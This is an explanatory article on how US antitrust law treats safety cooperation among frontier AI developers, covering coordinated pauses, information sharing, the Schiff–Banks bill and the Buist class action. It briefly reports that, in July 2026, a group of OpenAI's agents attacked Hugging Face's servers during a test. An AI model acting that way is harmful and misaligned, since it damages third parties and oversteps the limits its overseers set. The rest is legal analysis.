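# Antitrust protection for AI safety cooperation: affirmative defence or immunity

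## Why does cooperation on AI safety raise an antitrust question?

United States antitrust law protects competition between businesses. Its oldest federal statute, the Sherman Act of 1890, forbids competitors to make agreements that restrain trade. The companies that build the most capable ("frontier") AI systems, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceXAI, compete for the same customers, but some also cooperate on safety. They have tested each other's models and set up channels for sharing information about threats, and in 2026 their chief executives began to talk publicly about slowing down together. A court could treat some of that cooperation as an unlawful agreement between rivals, even if every participant wanted to prevent a disaster.

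Congress can reduce this risk by giving firms an affirmative defence or an immunity. An affirmative defence is a ground for escaping liability that the accused firm must plead and prove in court. An immunity protects a firm from the lawsuit itself, so the judge dismisses a covered claim at the outset. In July 2026, Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, proposed the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act (the Schiff–Banks bill), which would give narrow protection to information-sharing. How much the choice between a defence and an immunity matters depends on what existing law forbids, who can enforce it and what a firm could lose.

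### What section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act outlaws every "contract, combination ... or conspiracy, in restraint of trade", so there is no violation without an agreement. A developer that decides on its own to stop work on a dangerous model, hoping that its rivals will do the same, has not broken section 1, and the Supreme Court has held that parallel behaviour by rivals is not by itself a conspiracy. But a court can infer an unwritten agreement from what the firms said and did.

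Read literally, the section would also prohibit nearly every commercial contract, since any contract restricts the parties to some extent. Courts therefore apply it only to unreasonable restraints, which they identify in two ways. Under the per se rule, judges condemn certain agreements without examining their effects or purpose. The typical cases are agreements to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output, according to Felstead's (2025) *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, a survey of the problem from the Center for Law & AI Risk. Under the rule of reason, which governs most antitrust litigation, judges weigh an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits to competition.

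The rule a judge applies to a safety agreement matters a great deal. Under the per se rule, a firm cannot defend itself by arguing that it acted to prevent a catastrophe. Even the rule of reason fits awkwardly, because it counts only benefits to competition, and a lower chance of an AI-assisted cyberattack is not obviously such a benefit.

### Who can enforce the law, and what a loss costs

The Department of Justice can bring civil cases, and it alone can prosecute antitrust crimes. The Sherman Act sets maximum penalties of a $100 million fine for a company and ten years in prison for an individual. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brings civil cases under its own statute's ban on unfair methods of competition. State attorneys general can sue under federal law on behalf of their residents, or under their states' own antitrust laws. Private plaintiffs, the people and businesses injured by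 a violation, can also sue under federal and state law. They bring most antitrust suits, according to FTC guidance that Felstead quotes.

Private suits worry a company's lawyers because of the potential liability as well as the number of suits. Under the Clayton Act of 1914, a successful private plaintiff ordinarily recovers treble damages, which are three times the proven loss. The defendant must also pay the plaintiff's reasonable legal fees, but has no matching right to recover its own fees if it wins. Liability is joint and several, so the plaintiff can collect the whole judgment from any one of the firms that took part. The Supreme Court ruled in *Texas Industries v. Radcliff Materials* (1981) that federal antitrust law gives a firm that has paid more than its share no right of contribution from the others.

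Suppose that four AI firms agree to hold back a product, and a jury finds that the agreement cost their customers $100 million. The court triples that to $300 million and adds the customers' legal fees. If three of the firms have already settled for $10 million each, the court subtracts their $30 million from the tripled amount, and the fourth firm owes the remaining $270 million, even if it had the smallest market share and joined last. This gives defendants a strong motive to settle early, whatever they think of their chances at trial, and gives firms an even stronger motive not to join such an agreement at all.

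Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, argues that the fear of an antitrust lawsuit deters cooperation that would probably survive one. The argument is plausible, but most of the evidence for it is what AI firms say about themselves. Anthropic told a federal agency in 2024 that clearer antitrust rules would help determine whether and how AI developers can work together on safety standards. Companies that want legal protection have reason to describe the law as an obstacle, and nobody has measured how many safety projects this fear has stopped.

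The outcome of a lawsuit also depends on who has to prove what. The party with the burden of proof on a fact must persuade the court of it, and loses on that fact if the evidence is evenly balanced. The ordinary civil standard is the preponderance of the evidence, which requires that party to show that its version is more likely than not. In a criminal case, the government must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. In a private section 1 suit, the plaintiff must normally prove that the defendants made an agreement, that it unreasonably restrained trade and that it injured the plaintiff.

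A new statute can leave that arrangement alone or give the defendants more to prove. Suppose Congress protects agreements made for the sake of safety, and two firms' internal messages are equally strong evidence of a safety purpose and of a wish to keep a rival's product off the market. The firms lose the protection if they have to prove that their purpose was safety, but they keep it, with the same conduct and messages, if the plaintiff has to disprove that purpose.

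### Four kinds of safety cooperation

Felstead's 2025 paper lists seven ways AI developers could cooperate. For antitrust purposes, these fall into four kinds: sharing information about threats and incidents, joint testing, common safety standards, and coordinated delay.

Sharing threat and incident information means telling competitors about, for example, a new trick for getting past a model's safeguards or a near miss during training. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced an agreement for such exchanges in March 2025. Felstead notes that it has published very little about how they work. The exchanges raise an antitrust concern because a report of dangerous behaviour in an unreleased model can also reveal what the model can do and roughly when it will go on sale, and firms that know each other's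 plans may compete less hard. Careful drafting can remove much of this risk, since a warning is usually just as useful without the release date.

In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own internal safety evaluations on the other's models and published the findings. The exercise covered only models that were already on the market. Felstead suggests that fear of antitrust scrutiny may explain this limit. That is conjecture, but he has a stronger case that sharing unreleased models and proprietary research would bring more legal uncertainty. Outside testing would also be most useful for unreleased models, because the developer can still change them before release. More ambitious cooperation would have firms pool computing power for safety work, or build a model together to use as a test subject.

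Common safety standards are shared rules for evaluating models and governing their use. They let outsiders check developers' safety claims and compare them. A standard can also harm competition, for instance if the largest firms write requirements that only they can afford to meet. A standard may also belong in the next category if it restricts supply. An agreed method for measuring whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon is a technical document, but a shared promise not to release any model that scores above a certain level is an agreement about supply.

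Coordinated delay is an agreement between competitors to postpone or limit the training, testing, release or use of AI systems. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett described a detailed version in a 2023 paper on "coordinated pausing", and Felstead uses it as his test case. Developers would evaluate their frontier models for dangerous capabilities. Whenever a model failed, its developer would stop training it and stop work on similar models. The other developers would be told of the failure and pause their similar work. All of them would hold back related research from publication, and work would resume only once certain safety thresholds had been met.

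Alaga and Schuett describe four ways of setting this up, and Felstead's legal assessment changes sharply from one to the next although the pause itself stays much the same:

- If developers make no commitments and pause only under public pressure, he sees little antitrust concern, because there is no agreement.
- If they sign a contract with each other to pause, there is a considerable risk that a court will apply the per se rule.
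- If each developer instead signs separately with the same outside auditor, and promises to pause when the auditor reports a failure at any of them, one firm's failed test still suppresses another firm's output. Felstead thinks that an independent auditor and objective tests would help the firms to argue for the rule of reason.
- If a law requires the pause, firms that obey it do not violate antitrust law.

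It can be hard to tell whether a company is acting alone or agreeing with a competitor. OpenAI's charter has long promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does. OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI could decide to stop competing on its own, but assisting the other project presumably needs that project's consent. Felstead points out that carrying out the promise might therefore count as an agreement with a competitor to restrict output. He adds that OpenAI may never carry it out, since the charter does not define which projects qualify.

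Coordinated delay is legally the hardest of the four kinds because restriction is the purpose of the agreement. When firms exchange warnings or test each other's models, any loss of competition is a side effect that they can try to reduce. A joint pause works only if customers wait longer for better products and no participant supplies them sooner. That is an output restriction, and in *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984) the Supreme Court described limits on output as a paradigm of what Congress meant the Sherman Act to prohibit. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide from the law firm Holland & Knight for companies considering such arrangements, warns that a plaintiff can characterise them as agreements between competitors to restrict output or slow innovation.

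AI firms could argue that the per se rule should not apply to a safety pause. The Court did not apply it in *NCAA* because a sports league cannot exist unless its members agree on some restraints. Judges also hesitate to apply the rule to types of arrangement they have little experience with, and a safety pause among AI developers would certainly be unfamiliar. But the firms could still lose under the rule of reason, as the college sports association did in *NCAA*.

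### What the firms did and asked for in 2026

The first widely reported cooperation of the year concerned distillation, in which one developer queries another's model at scale and trains its own model on the answers. This can transfer a good part of the original's abilities at a fraction of the cost. Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) cites an April Bloomberg report that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had joined forces against Chinese actors who were replicating their proprietary work. Semafor asked Omeed Assefi, the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, about the case. He declined to discuss it but said that his team monitors such things in the AI field. The firms were sharing information, the first of the four kinds of cooperation, as much to protect their products as to protect the public.

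By the summer, discussion had turned to slowing AI development. An Anthropic essay on AI systems that might design their own successors ended by calling for a slowdown. In June, Felstead (2026) warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law might prevent the coordinated, verified pause Anthropic had in mind. In July, a large group of OpenAI's agents, AI systems acting with little supervision, attacked the servers of the AI company Hugging Face during a test.

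Anthropic's chief executive cited that attack when he returned to the argument on 12 September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed that every frontier company admit outside evaluators with employee-like access, that companies in democratic countries then coordinate on "common safety standards as well as limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress", and that governments seek a wider international understanding. He wrote that some of the coordination in the second step was "legally challenging" and would need government support, but he did not want companies to wait for Congress to act. In a passage that appears in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he wrote that passing laws takes time and that companies should meanwhile work together voluntarily on standards.

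On antitrust, he wrote that the government need not take part in the companies' discussions but would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", as quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, summarises this as a request to let competing developers discuss joint limits on the pace of development. If that is right, the conversations would be about coordinated delay, and a waiver for them might not cover whatever they produced. A second difficulty is that the Justice Department can promise not to sue, but its promise does not bind private plaintiffs. Removing or limiting their claims requires an act of Congress.

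OpenAI took a different position within days. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had endorsed the idea of pacing, but he wrote that the company saw no need to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation before starting work, in a post quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. On 15 September Chris Lehane, OpenAI's global policy chief, told reporters in Washington that OpenAI had been in safety talks with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and that the three firms needed no waiver for them, NDTV Profit reported. He compared the talks to airlines' cooperation on safety.

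Anthropic and OpenAI may disagree less than it seems. Amodei asked for protection for certain kinds of conversation, while Lehane spoke of safety matters in general. A firm could consistently believe that it may share incident reports without permission but may not agree on a release date. The public accounts do not say what the three firms discussed, so it is unknown whether they kept to the legally safer topics.

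On 18 September, four consumers filed *Buist v. Anthropic*, a proposed class action under section 1 of the Sherman Act, against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in the federal court for the Northern District of California. They pay for subscriptions to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini, and they seek treble damages and an injunction. According to CBS News, they argue that a coordinated slowdown gives subscribers less for their money. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) describes a complaint based almost entirely on executives' public statements and press reports, with no internal documents or confidential witnesses. The plaintiffs do not claim that the safety concerns are fake. They treat Amodei's essay as the offer and his rivals' replies as the acceptance, and they cite the request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating. A request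 for legal protection can therefore be used as evidence against companies that don't yet have that protection. These are still allegations, and public agreement with an essay may fall well short of an agreement to restrain trade.

In November, Amodei turned towards legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law that would include speed limits to prevent AI systems from fully taking over their own improvement, and lists steps that Anthropic has meanwhile taken on its own. Neither route needs an antitrust waiver, because a company that obeys a statute or acts alone has made no agreement with its competitors.

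## What can AI firms lawfully share or agree under present law?

Present law probably lets AI firms exchange technical warnings and test each other's models, provided they do not share their commercial plans. Miller, a practising antitrust lawyer, thinks they have more room for joint safety work than the argument over a waiver suggests. An agreement to slow down together would be much harder to defend legally. No court has ruled on either kind of agreement between AI developers, so lawyers must reason from cases about other industries.

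### How the burden moves under the rule of reason

Suppose three developers agree to test each other's new models for dangerous biological knowledge, with each holding a new model back for thirty days while the other two test it. Their subscribers sue. If the judge applies the rule of reason, the burden of proof shifts between the two sides in a sequence that the Supreme Court confirmed in *Ohio v. American Express* (2018).

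The subscribers must first prove that the agreement has a substantial anticompetitive effect that harms consumers in the relevant market, which is roughly the set of products that customers treat as substitutes. They can prove this directly by showing higher prices, lower output or poorer quality. They can also prove it indirectly by showing that the defendants have market power and offering some evidence that the agreement harms competition.

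The American Express case ended at this step. The company forbade shops that accepted its cards to steer customers towards cheaper ones. The federal government and several states sued, and after a seven-week trial the district judge agreed that the rule was anticompetitive because it raised the fees that shops paid. The Supreme Court ruled for American Express by five votes to four. The majority reasoned that a card network sells a single transaction to a shop and a cardholder at once, and that American Express used the higher fees to pay for cardholders' rewards. The plaintiffs lost because they had not shown that the rule raised the cost of the whole transaction above a competitive level, reduced the number of transactions, or stifled competition in some other way.

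Most plaintiffs in rule-of-reason cases fail to show a substantial anticompetitive effect. In a later case the Court cited a count by a group of professors, who found that courts had disposed of 809 out of 897 such cases since 1977 for that reason. The AI subscribers might do better, because the three developers compete with each other, whereas American Express had imposed its rule on its own merchants. The majority in American Express accepted that courts need not always define a market precisely when competitors agree not to compete. If the harm is obvious, a judge can take a "quick look" and turn almost at once to the defendants' justification.

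The subscribers can also point to a finished model that they could not use for thirty days. An agreement to slow research would be harder to attack, because nobody knows what the firms would otherwise have built. Judge Rita Lin, of the federal district court hearing *Buist*, recently dismissed consumers' claims that Google's default-search agreements had held back innovation. The consumers had no evidence that better search options would have existed without those agreements, according to Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026).

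If the subscribers prove harm, the developers must show a procompetitive rationale, a reason to think the agreement improves competition or what customers can buy. Safety tests that make a model more reliable could qualify. How much the developers have to prove is less clear. SCOTUSblog's account of the American Express decision refers to the "burden of going forward with the evidence". On that view, the developers need only produce enough evidence to put the benefit in dispute, and the subscribers must still persuade the court that the agreement is unreasonable overall. Some judges instead expect defendants to prove the benefit.

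The subscribers can still win by showing that the developers could reasonably have achieved the same benefit with less harm to competition. *National Collegiate Athletic Association v. Alston* (2021) reached this step. College athletes challenged limits on what colleges could give them. As the antitrust scholar Hovenkamp (2021) recounts, the trial judge found that the limits let the colleges use their power as dominant buyers of the athletes' labour to cap pay. The association answered that fans value amateur sport as distinct from professional sport. The judge accepted part of this argument, but she found that the colleges could preserve the distinction and still offer athletes more education-related benefits, such as graduate scholarships and paid internships. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld her order.

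The Court also warned judges against striking down an agreement just because they can imagine a slightly less restrictive one. The alternative has to be substantially less restrictive. In the AI example, the subscribers might propose a ten-day hold, or testing by an independent laboratory that never tells one developer about another's launch. It would help the developers' defence to have minutes of a meeting at which they considered both ideas and found technical reasons against them.

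Some courts add a fourth step. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court whose rulings bind the judge in *Buist*, held in *Epic Games v. Apple* (2023) that a trial judge must still weigh the harm against the benefits after a plaintiff has failed to prove a less restrictive alternative. The developers could therefore lose even if their agreement has a real benefit and there is no less restrictive way to achieve it.

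Courts usually apply the same steps to a bare exchange of information. The risk depends heavily on what the firms exchange and how current it is. In July 2026 the Third Circuit revived a suit against Atlantic City casino-hotels that had allegedly fed current, non-public prices and occupancy figures into shared pricing software. A year earlier, the Ninth Circuit had upheld the dismissal of a similar suit about Las Vegas hotels, though Legal 500 notes that the allegations differed. Using a common intermediary thus offers no sure protection. AI developers that send each other release dates through an industry body have still exchanged them. They can omit such dates when they warn each other about a jailbreak, a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards.

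### Ancillary restraints

Before any of these steps, the judge must decide whether the rule of reason applies to the thirty-day hold. The subscribers will call the hold an agreement to restrict output and ask for the per se rule. The developers will argue that it is an ancillary restraint, a limit on competition that is secondary to a legitimate joint project and reasonably necessary for it.

The distinction between "naked" restraints and those that support a legitimate deal goes back to *United States v. Addyston Pipe & Steel* (1898), an appeals court decision by William Howard Taft. For example, someone will pay more for a bakery if the seller promises not to open another one across the street. That promise restricts competition, but it helps a useful sale go ahead. The defendants in *Addyston* were six makers of iron pipe who had divided up contracts among themselves. Their agreement was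 a naked restraint because it didn't support any sale or joint business.

The thirty-day hold is arguably ancillary, because the testers need time with a model before its public release. That argument would be weaker if the tests took only a week, and it would fail if the developers also held back models that nobody was testing. The French technology site Clubic reasons similarly about the 2026 slowdown proposals, saying that the ancillary restraints argument becomes much weaker once the pause is the core of the agreement. Holland & Knight contrasts a promise to slow capability development collectively with a promise to invest jointly in safety research while each firm decides its own timeline. Only the second involves a joint project to which a restriction could be ancillary.

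John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge told reporters that the AI firms had limited their own options by the way they framed their proposals. He suggested that they could have talked about developing safety protocols together, with slower releases as a consequence. This is sound drafting advice, but a judge will look at what the firms do as well as what they call it. Calling an agreement a safety protocol will not help them if the protocol has no substance and the firms do delay releases.

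The ancillary restraints doctrine also will not usually get a case dismissed early. In *Deslandes v. McDonald's* (2023), workers sued over a clause that stopped the chain's restaurants from hiring each other's staff. The trial judge dismissed their per se claim because the clause was part of a franchise agreement. The Seventh Circuit reversed, holding that ancillarity is a defence, so plaintiffs need not rebut it in the complaint. In a court that followed this approach, AI developers would have to hand over documents and call witnesses before they learned whether the per se rule applied to them.

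### Does safety count as a justification?

So far the developers have argued that testing gives customers a better product. They may want to argue more directly that unrestrained competition in AI is dangerous. The main obstacle to that argument is the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978).

The society's code of ethics forbade competitive bidding. An engineer could not discuss prices with a potential customer until the customer had chosen an engineer. The rule applied however simple the project or sophisticated the customer. When the government sued, the society replied that price competition would tempt engineers to do cheap, inferior work and endanger the public. The district judge made no finding on whether this was true, because he thought the rule was illegal either way.

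The Supreme Court agreed with him. Even under the rule of reason, a defendant cannot argue that competition is itself unreasonable. The Court called the society's argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act" and said it confirmed the government's case, since the society was in effect admitting that it wanted to suppress price competition. The work's importance to public safety made no difference. Badly made cars, drugs, food and aircraft parts can all cause serious harm, and the Court thought that an exception for dangerous products would come close to repealing the Act.

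Some public statements by AI firms and their staff sound uncomfortably like the engineers' defence. The *Buist* complaint cites a July 2026 statement in which senior employees of several developers acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow", according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). The employees were describing the familiar problem that each firm would prefer a slower race but none wants to slow down first. A plaintiff can present the same statement as a complaint about competition. The *Buist* plaintiffs object to what they call the "shortcut" of collective restraint, though not to each company deciding for itself to slow down.

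The 1978 precedent still holds. In *Alston*, the college association asked for leniency because of its members' educational role. The Court replied that it had regularly refused such requests from defendants who said their restraints served "uniquely important social objectives beyond enhancing competition", and that anyone who wanted an exception should ask Congress. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a panel of antitrust experts about AI safety pacts and published their answers in *AI & Antitrust* (2026). One expert wrote that the 1978 decision arguably stops courts from weighing safety benefits against competitive harm, and feared that an exception for safety would lead to exceptions for many other social causes. Another thought that the rule of reason could handle legitimate cooperation. Both could be right if firms can express the benefits of their cooperation in terms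 of competition.

One way to do that is to treat safety as part of a product's quality. Even in the engineers' case, the Court accepted that ethical rules may promote competition, and it told the society it could seek permission to adopt a narrower rule against deceptively low bids. In *California Dental Association v. FTC* (1999), the Court was willing to consider that limits on dentists' advertising might help competition, because patients find it hard to check claims about price and quality. Most customers can't check whether an AI model will leak their data or obey malicious instructions hidden in a web page. A common test would let them favour the safer model and give developers a reason to compete on safety. This is a good argument for joint testing and shared standards, but a much weaker one for an agreement to pause development.

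David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that agreements that prevent a catastrophic risk increase output and so promote competition, and that the ancillary restraints doctrine protects them, Clubic reports. If a six-month pause cost customers $1 billion but cut the chance of a $500 billion disaster by one percentage point, the expected saving would be $5 billion, five times the cost. A court would want evidence for the one-point reduction in risk, on which experts disagree widely. It would also have to decide whether it may count losses avoided by hospitals or power companies as a benefit in the market for AI models. In *Alston*, the Supreme Court left open a similar question about benefits in a different market because the parties had not argued it.

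Felstead raises the possibility that courts might treat frontier AI as different in kind because its risks are catastrophic and fall largely on people who have no part in any transaction with the developers. The second reason only weakly distinguishes AI from the engineers' case, since a collapsing bridge also kills people who never hired an engineer. The scale of the danger is a real difference, but the Court rejected the engineers' defence without asking how large the danger was. A trial judge who wanted to make an exception for AI would have to explain why that approach no longer applies.

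A lower court has made one exception for something close to safety, and it set demanding terms. The American Medical Association used to tell doctors that it was unethical to work with chiropractors, and chiropractors sued. In *Wilk v. American Medical Association* (1983), the Seventh Circuit allowed the association to argue that it had acted out of concern for patients. To succeed, the association had to prove that:

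- its concern for scientific method in patient care was genuine;
- the concern was objectively reasonable;
- the concern was the dominant motive for what it did;
- it could not have met the concern adequately in a way that restricted competition less.

The association lost after a second trial, partly because it had not shown that a public education campaign would have been inadequate. *Wilk* does not bind other circuits, and its consistency with the 1978 decision is debatable. AI firms could still ask a court to adopt a similar defence for catastrophic risk, but they would have to prove every element. A judge who thought public warnings or government regulation were workable alternatives could reject the defence on the last element.

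### What happened when car makers cooperated on pollution

Enforcers have sometimes found that competitors who cooperated on reducing harm were agreeing to do less to reduce it. In January 1969 the Justice Department sued the Automobile Manufacturers Association and the four big American car makers: General Motors, Ford, Chrysler and American Motors. The companies had been working together on pollution-control devices since the 1950s and had agreed to share the relevant patents without royalties. This arrangement appeared to serve the public, since each company could use the others' inventions.

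The government alleged that the arrangement had removed the incentive to invent. No company would gain customers by developing a new device first if every rival could have it for free and all had agreed to install it on the same date. According to the complaint, the companies had also agreed to delay devices that they could have fitted sooner. The companies settled in October 1969 without admitting the allegations or paying a fine. The consent decree, a settlement that a court can enforce, barred them from agreeing to hold back the development or installation of pollution controls, restricted their exchange of confidential technical information, and required them to license patents. The settlement did not stop private suits over the same conduct, but crop farmers who sued over smog damage failed to establish that antitrust law gave them a claim.

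The European Commission's case concerned a narrower agreement. Modern diesel cars can inject a urea solution called AdBlue into their exhaust to neutralise nitrogen oxides. A car that uses more AdBlue cleans its exhaust better, but it needs a bigger tank or more frequent refills. Between 2009 and 2014, engineers from Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group, which includes Audi and Porsche, met regularly to discuss the technology. In July 2021 the Commission found that the companies had reached an understanding on tank sizes and refill distances, and had assured each other that none would clean its exhaust more thoroughly than the law required. It fined Volkswagen about €502 million and BMW about €373 million, for a total of €875 million. It did not fine Daimler, which had revealed the cartel.

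The Commission told the companies that some of their engineers' cooperation raised no competition concerns: a standard filler neck for the AdBlue tank, common quality standards for the fluid, and joint work on dosing software. This cooperation helped the technology work and left each company free to clean its exhaust better than the others did.

The decision rests on European law and does not bind American courts. The two cases are also imperfect guides to an AI pause, because the car makers allegedly held back a safety improvement, while AI firms would hold back a product to make it safer. The cases apply more closely to shared AI safety standards. If developers agree on a minimum set of tests and any of them may do more, customers can still reward the most careful one. An agreement that nobody will exceed the minimum would prevent this. Roger Alford, a law professor and former deputy head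 of the antitrust division, has warned AI firms about this form of "quality-fixing", in which competitors agree not to improve their products.

How firms write a standard also affects their antitrust risk. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), steel companies feared that a national fire-safety body would approve plastic conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires in walls. They recruited 230 people to join the body and vote against approval, and won by 394 votes to 390. The Supreme Court let stand a jury verdict against the largest steel conduit producer. An AI standards group would be at less legal risk if independent experts decided the technical questions and smaller developers had real influence, because safety arguments are less credible when they come from people recruited to vote a particular way.

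### What the agencies can offer

Firms that want more certainty can look to the joint policy statement on sharing cybersecurity information that the Justice Department and the FTC issued in April 2014. The agencies said that properly designed exchanges of cyber threat information were unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. The statement covers technical material such as threat signatures (patterns that identify an attack) and defensive measures, rather than prices, output, costs or strategic plans.

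The statement is still in force, but it predates the present AI industry. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, told the agencies that it does not adequately cover jailbreaks, data poisoning (the planting of harmful examples in a model's training data) and other flaws that AI developers now want to report to each other. The statement's reasoning extends fairly easily to most of these, since a jailbreak report, like a virus signature, is technical and defensive. It extends less easily to a report of what an unreleased model can do. A law firm writing on Mondaq concludes that the statement does not necessarily settle questions about the pace of development, capabilities or release dates.

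In 2000 the agencies published broader guidelines on collaborations among competitors, including "safety zones" for agreements they would not normally challenge. One zone covered collaborations whose members together held no more than 20 per cent of the market. Another covered joint research if at least three comparable independent research efforts remained outside it. The agencies withdrew the guidelines on 11 December 2024 without replacing them, partly because the guidelines did not address technologies such as AI. Even before then, the safety zones would have done little to protect a pact among all the leading developers, which together hold far more than 20 per cent of the market and leave few comparable research efforts outside.

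On 23 February 2026 the agencies opened a public inquiry into possible new guidance. Several experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) in July wanted the safety zones back, because lawyers can advise clients more easily when they have a clear rule to cite. In September the Justice Department was reported to be considering guidance specifically on AI safety. By mid-November 2026 the agencies had issued no replacement, and most of the experts on the Chamber's panel were still asking for one.

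Under the Justice Department's business review procedure, a firm can describe a proposed arrangement in writing, and the antitrust division may reply with a letter stating whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. In 2000 the division gave such a letter to the Electric Power Research Institute, which wanted energy companies to exchange information about cyber threats under rules that barred discussion of prices and future plans. The FTC has a similar procedure, under which the commissioners or their staff can issue advisory opinions.

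The business review procedure suits an arrangement like the thirty-day hold well. The developers could specify the tests, the length of the hold and the people who would see the results, and the division could object to particular terms before anyone signed. But the procedure covers only proposed conduct, so it cannot clear the safety talks that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have already held. It can also be slow. During the COVID-19 pandemic the division promised answers within seven days on certain health projects, which suggests it could move faster on AI if it chose to. The request and the reply normally become public, so a plaintiff could use the firms' description of their agreement against them.

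A favourable letter describes the department's own intentions, which can change. In 2015 the division told IEEE, an engineering standards body, that it did not plan to challenge a new patent policy. In 2020, under different leadership, the division issued a supplement in which it distanced itself from much of its earlier analysis. The FTC's commissioners can likewise withdraw an opinion, and an opinion from their staff does not bind them.

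Private plaintiffs and state attorneys general can sue without the agencies' permission, and judges decide what the Sherman Act means. Mondaq's analysis notes that courts may treat agency guidance as persuasive. If the three developers had a letter from the department approving their thirty-day hold, they could show it to the judge in the subscribers' suit, and a careful explanation of why the testers needed thirty days might well persuade her. She would still have to choose between the per se rule and the rule of reason, hear evidence on harm and benefits, and consider whether ten days would have been enough. If she found the hold unlawful, the developers would owe the subscribers treble damages, even though the department had said it would not challenge the hold.

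## How does an affirmative defence differ from an exemption and an immunity?

An exemption is a statutory rule that certain conduct does not violate the antitrust laws. An exemption can also be an affirmative defence, because that term refers to who must prove that the conduct is lawful. For example, if Congress exempted joint safety tests and made AI firms prove that their tests qualify, the provision would be both.

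Section 3 of the Schiff–Banks bill, the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), is headed "Antitrust exemption" and provides that certain cooperation "shall not be considered a violation" of the antitrust laws. A later subsection makes that exemption an affirmative defence. Senator Schiff's office (2026) calls it a "targeted affirmative defense" in a one-page summary, while Senator Banks's office (2026) calls it a "narrowly tailored antitrust safe harbor", a looser term for any rule that firms can follow to avoid liability.

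A firm with an immunity does not have to show that it behaved lawfully, because the judge must dismiss a covered claim even if it didn't. An immunity is therefore more valuable to the firm than an affirmative defence, but worse for anyone the firm has injured.

### Who must prove that an exemption applies

If Congress exempted joint safety tests without mentioning the burden of proof, courts would almost certainly place it on the AI firms, under a rule that appears in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Federal Trade Commission v. Morton Salt Co* (1948). Morton sold its best table salt for $1.60 a case, but customers that bought 50,000 cases within a year paid only $1.35. Only five companies, all owners of large retail chains, had ever bought that much. The Robinson–Patman Act forbade sellers to charge competing customers different prices if this might harm competition, except for discounts that reflected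 real savings in the seller's costs.

The Court held that Morton had to prove it had made such savings, and that the FTC did not have to disprove them, because whoever claims an exception to a statutory prohibition generally has the burden of proving it. The rule is also practical, since a seller knows its own costs best.

"Burden of proof" can mean the burden of producing evidence or the burden of persuading the jury. The Supreme Court separated the two in *Meacham v. Knolls Atomic Power Laboratory* (2008). Knolls, a contractor that designs reactors for the Navy, laid off 31 salaried employees, 30 of whom were at least 40 years old. Twenty-eight of them sued for age discrimination. The law exempted decisions based on "reasonable factors other than age". Both sides accepted that Knolls had to produce some evidence that its factors were reasonable, but they disagreed about who had to persuade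 the jury.

The Court decided that Knolls had to produce evidence that the exemption applied and also persuade the court that it did. It reasoned that Congress had set the exemption apart from the prohibition and written it to cover conduct "otherwise prohibited", which is the usual form of an affirmative defence. Justice David Souter admitted that the duty to persuade makes a case "harder and costlier to defend" than a duty only to produce evidence, but said employers who objected should take their complaint to Congress.

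Under the rule of reason, courts disagree about whether defendants must prove a benefit to competition or only produce evidence of one. The ruling leaves no such doubt for AI firms that rely on a separate statutory exemption. They must persuade the court that the exemption applies.

The same rule determines what plaintiffs must allege in their complaint. In *Cunningham v. Cornell University* (2025), university workers challenged their retirement plans' dealings with two financial companies. Federal pension law forbids a plan from doing business with a "party in interest", which includes any company that already provides the plan with services. A separate section exempts reasonable arrangements at a reasonable price. The Supreme Court unanimously held that the workers needed to allege only the forbidden transaction (Mann, 2025, *Justices clarify pleading rules for retirement-plan litigation*).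 Cornell would then have to raise the exemption.

The prohibition in *Cunningham* began with "except as provided in" the section containing the exemptions, but the exemptions were still not part of the plaintiffs' case. There were more than twenty, and the Court saw no sense in making every plaintiff rebut all of them. An affirmative defence is "not something the plaintiff must anticipate and negate in her pleading", according to the opinion as quoted by the law firm Baker Botts.

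Subscribers who sued AI developers over a joint test could therefore leave a safety exemption out of their complaint. Mann doubts that *Cunningham* will matter much, and no court has applied it to cooperation between AI firms. But the justices relied on a general rule about statutes, and lower courts had already reached similar results in antitrust cases. LexBlog describes a trend towards treating the antitrust exemption for farmers' co-operatives as an affirmative defence that the co-operative must prove.

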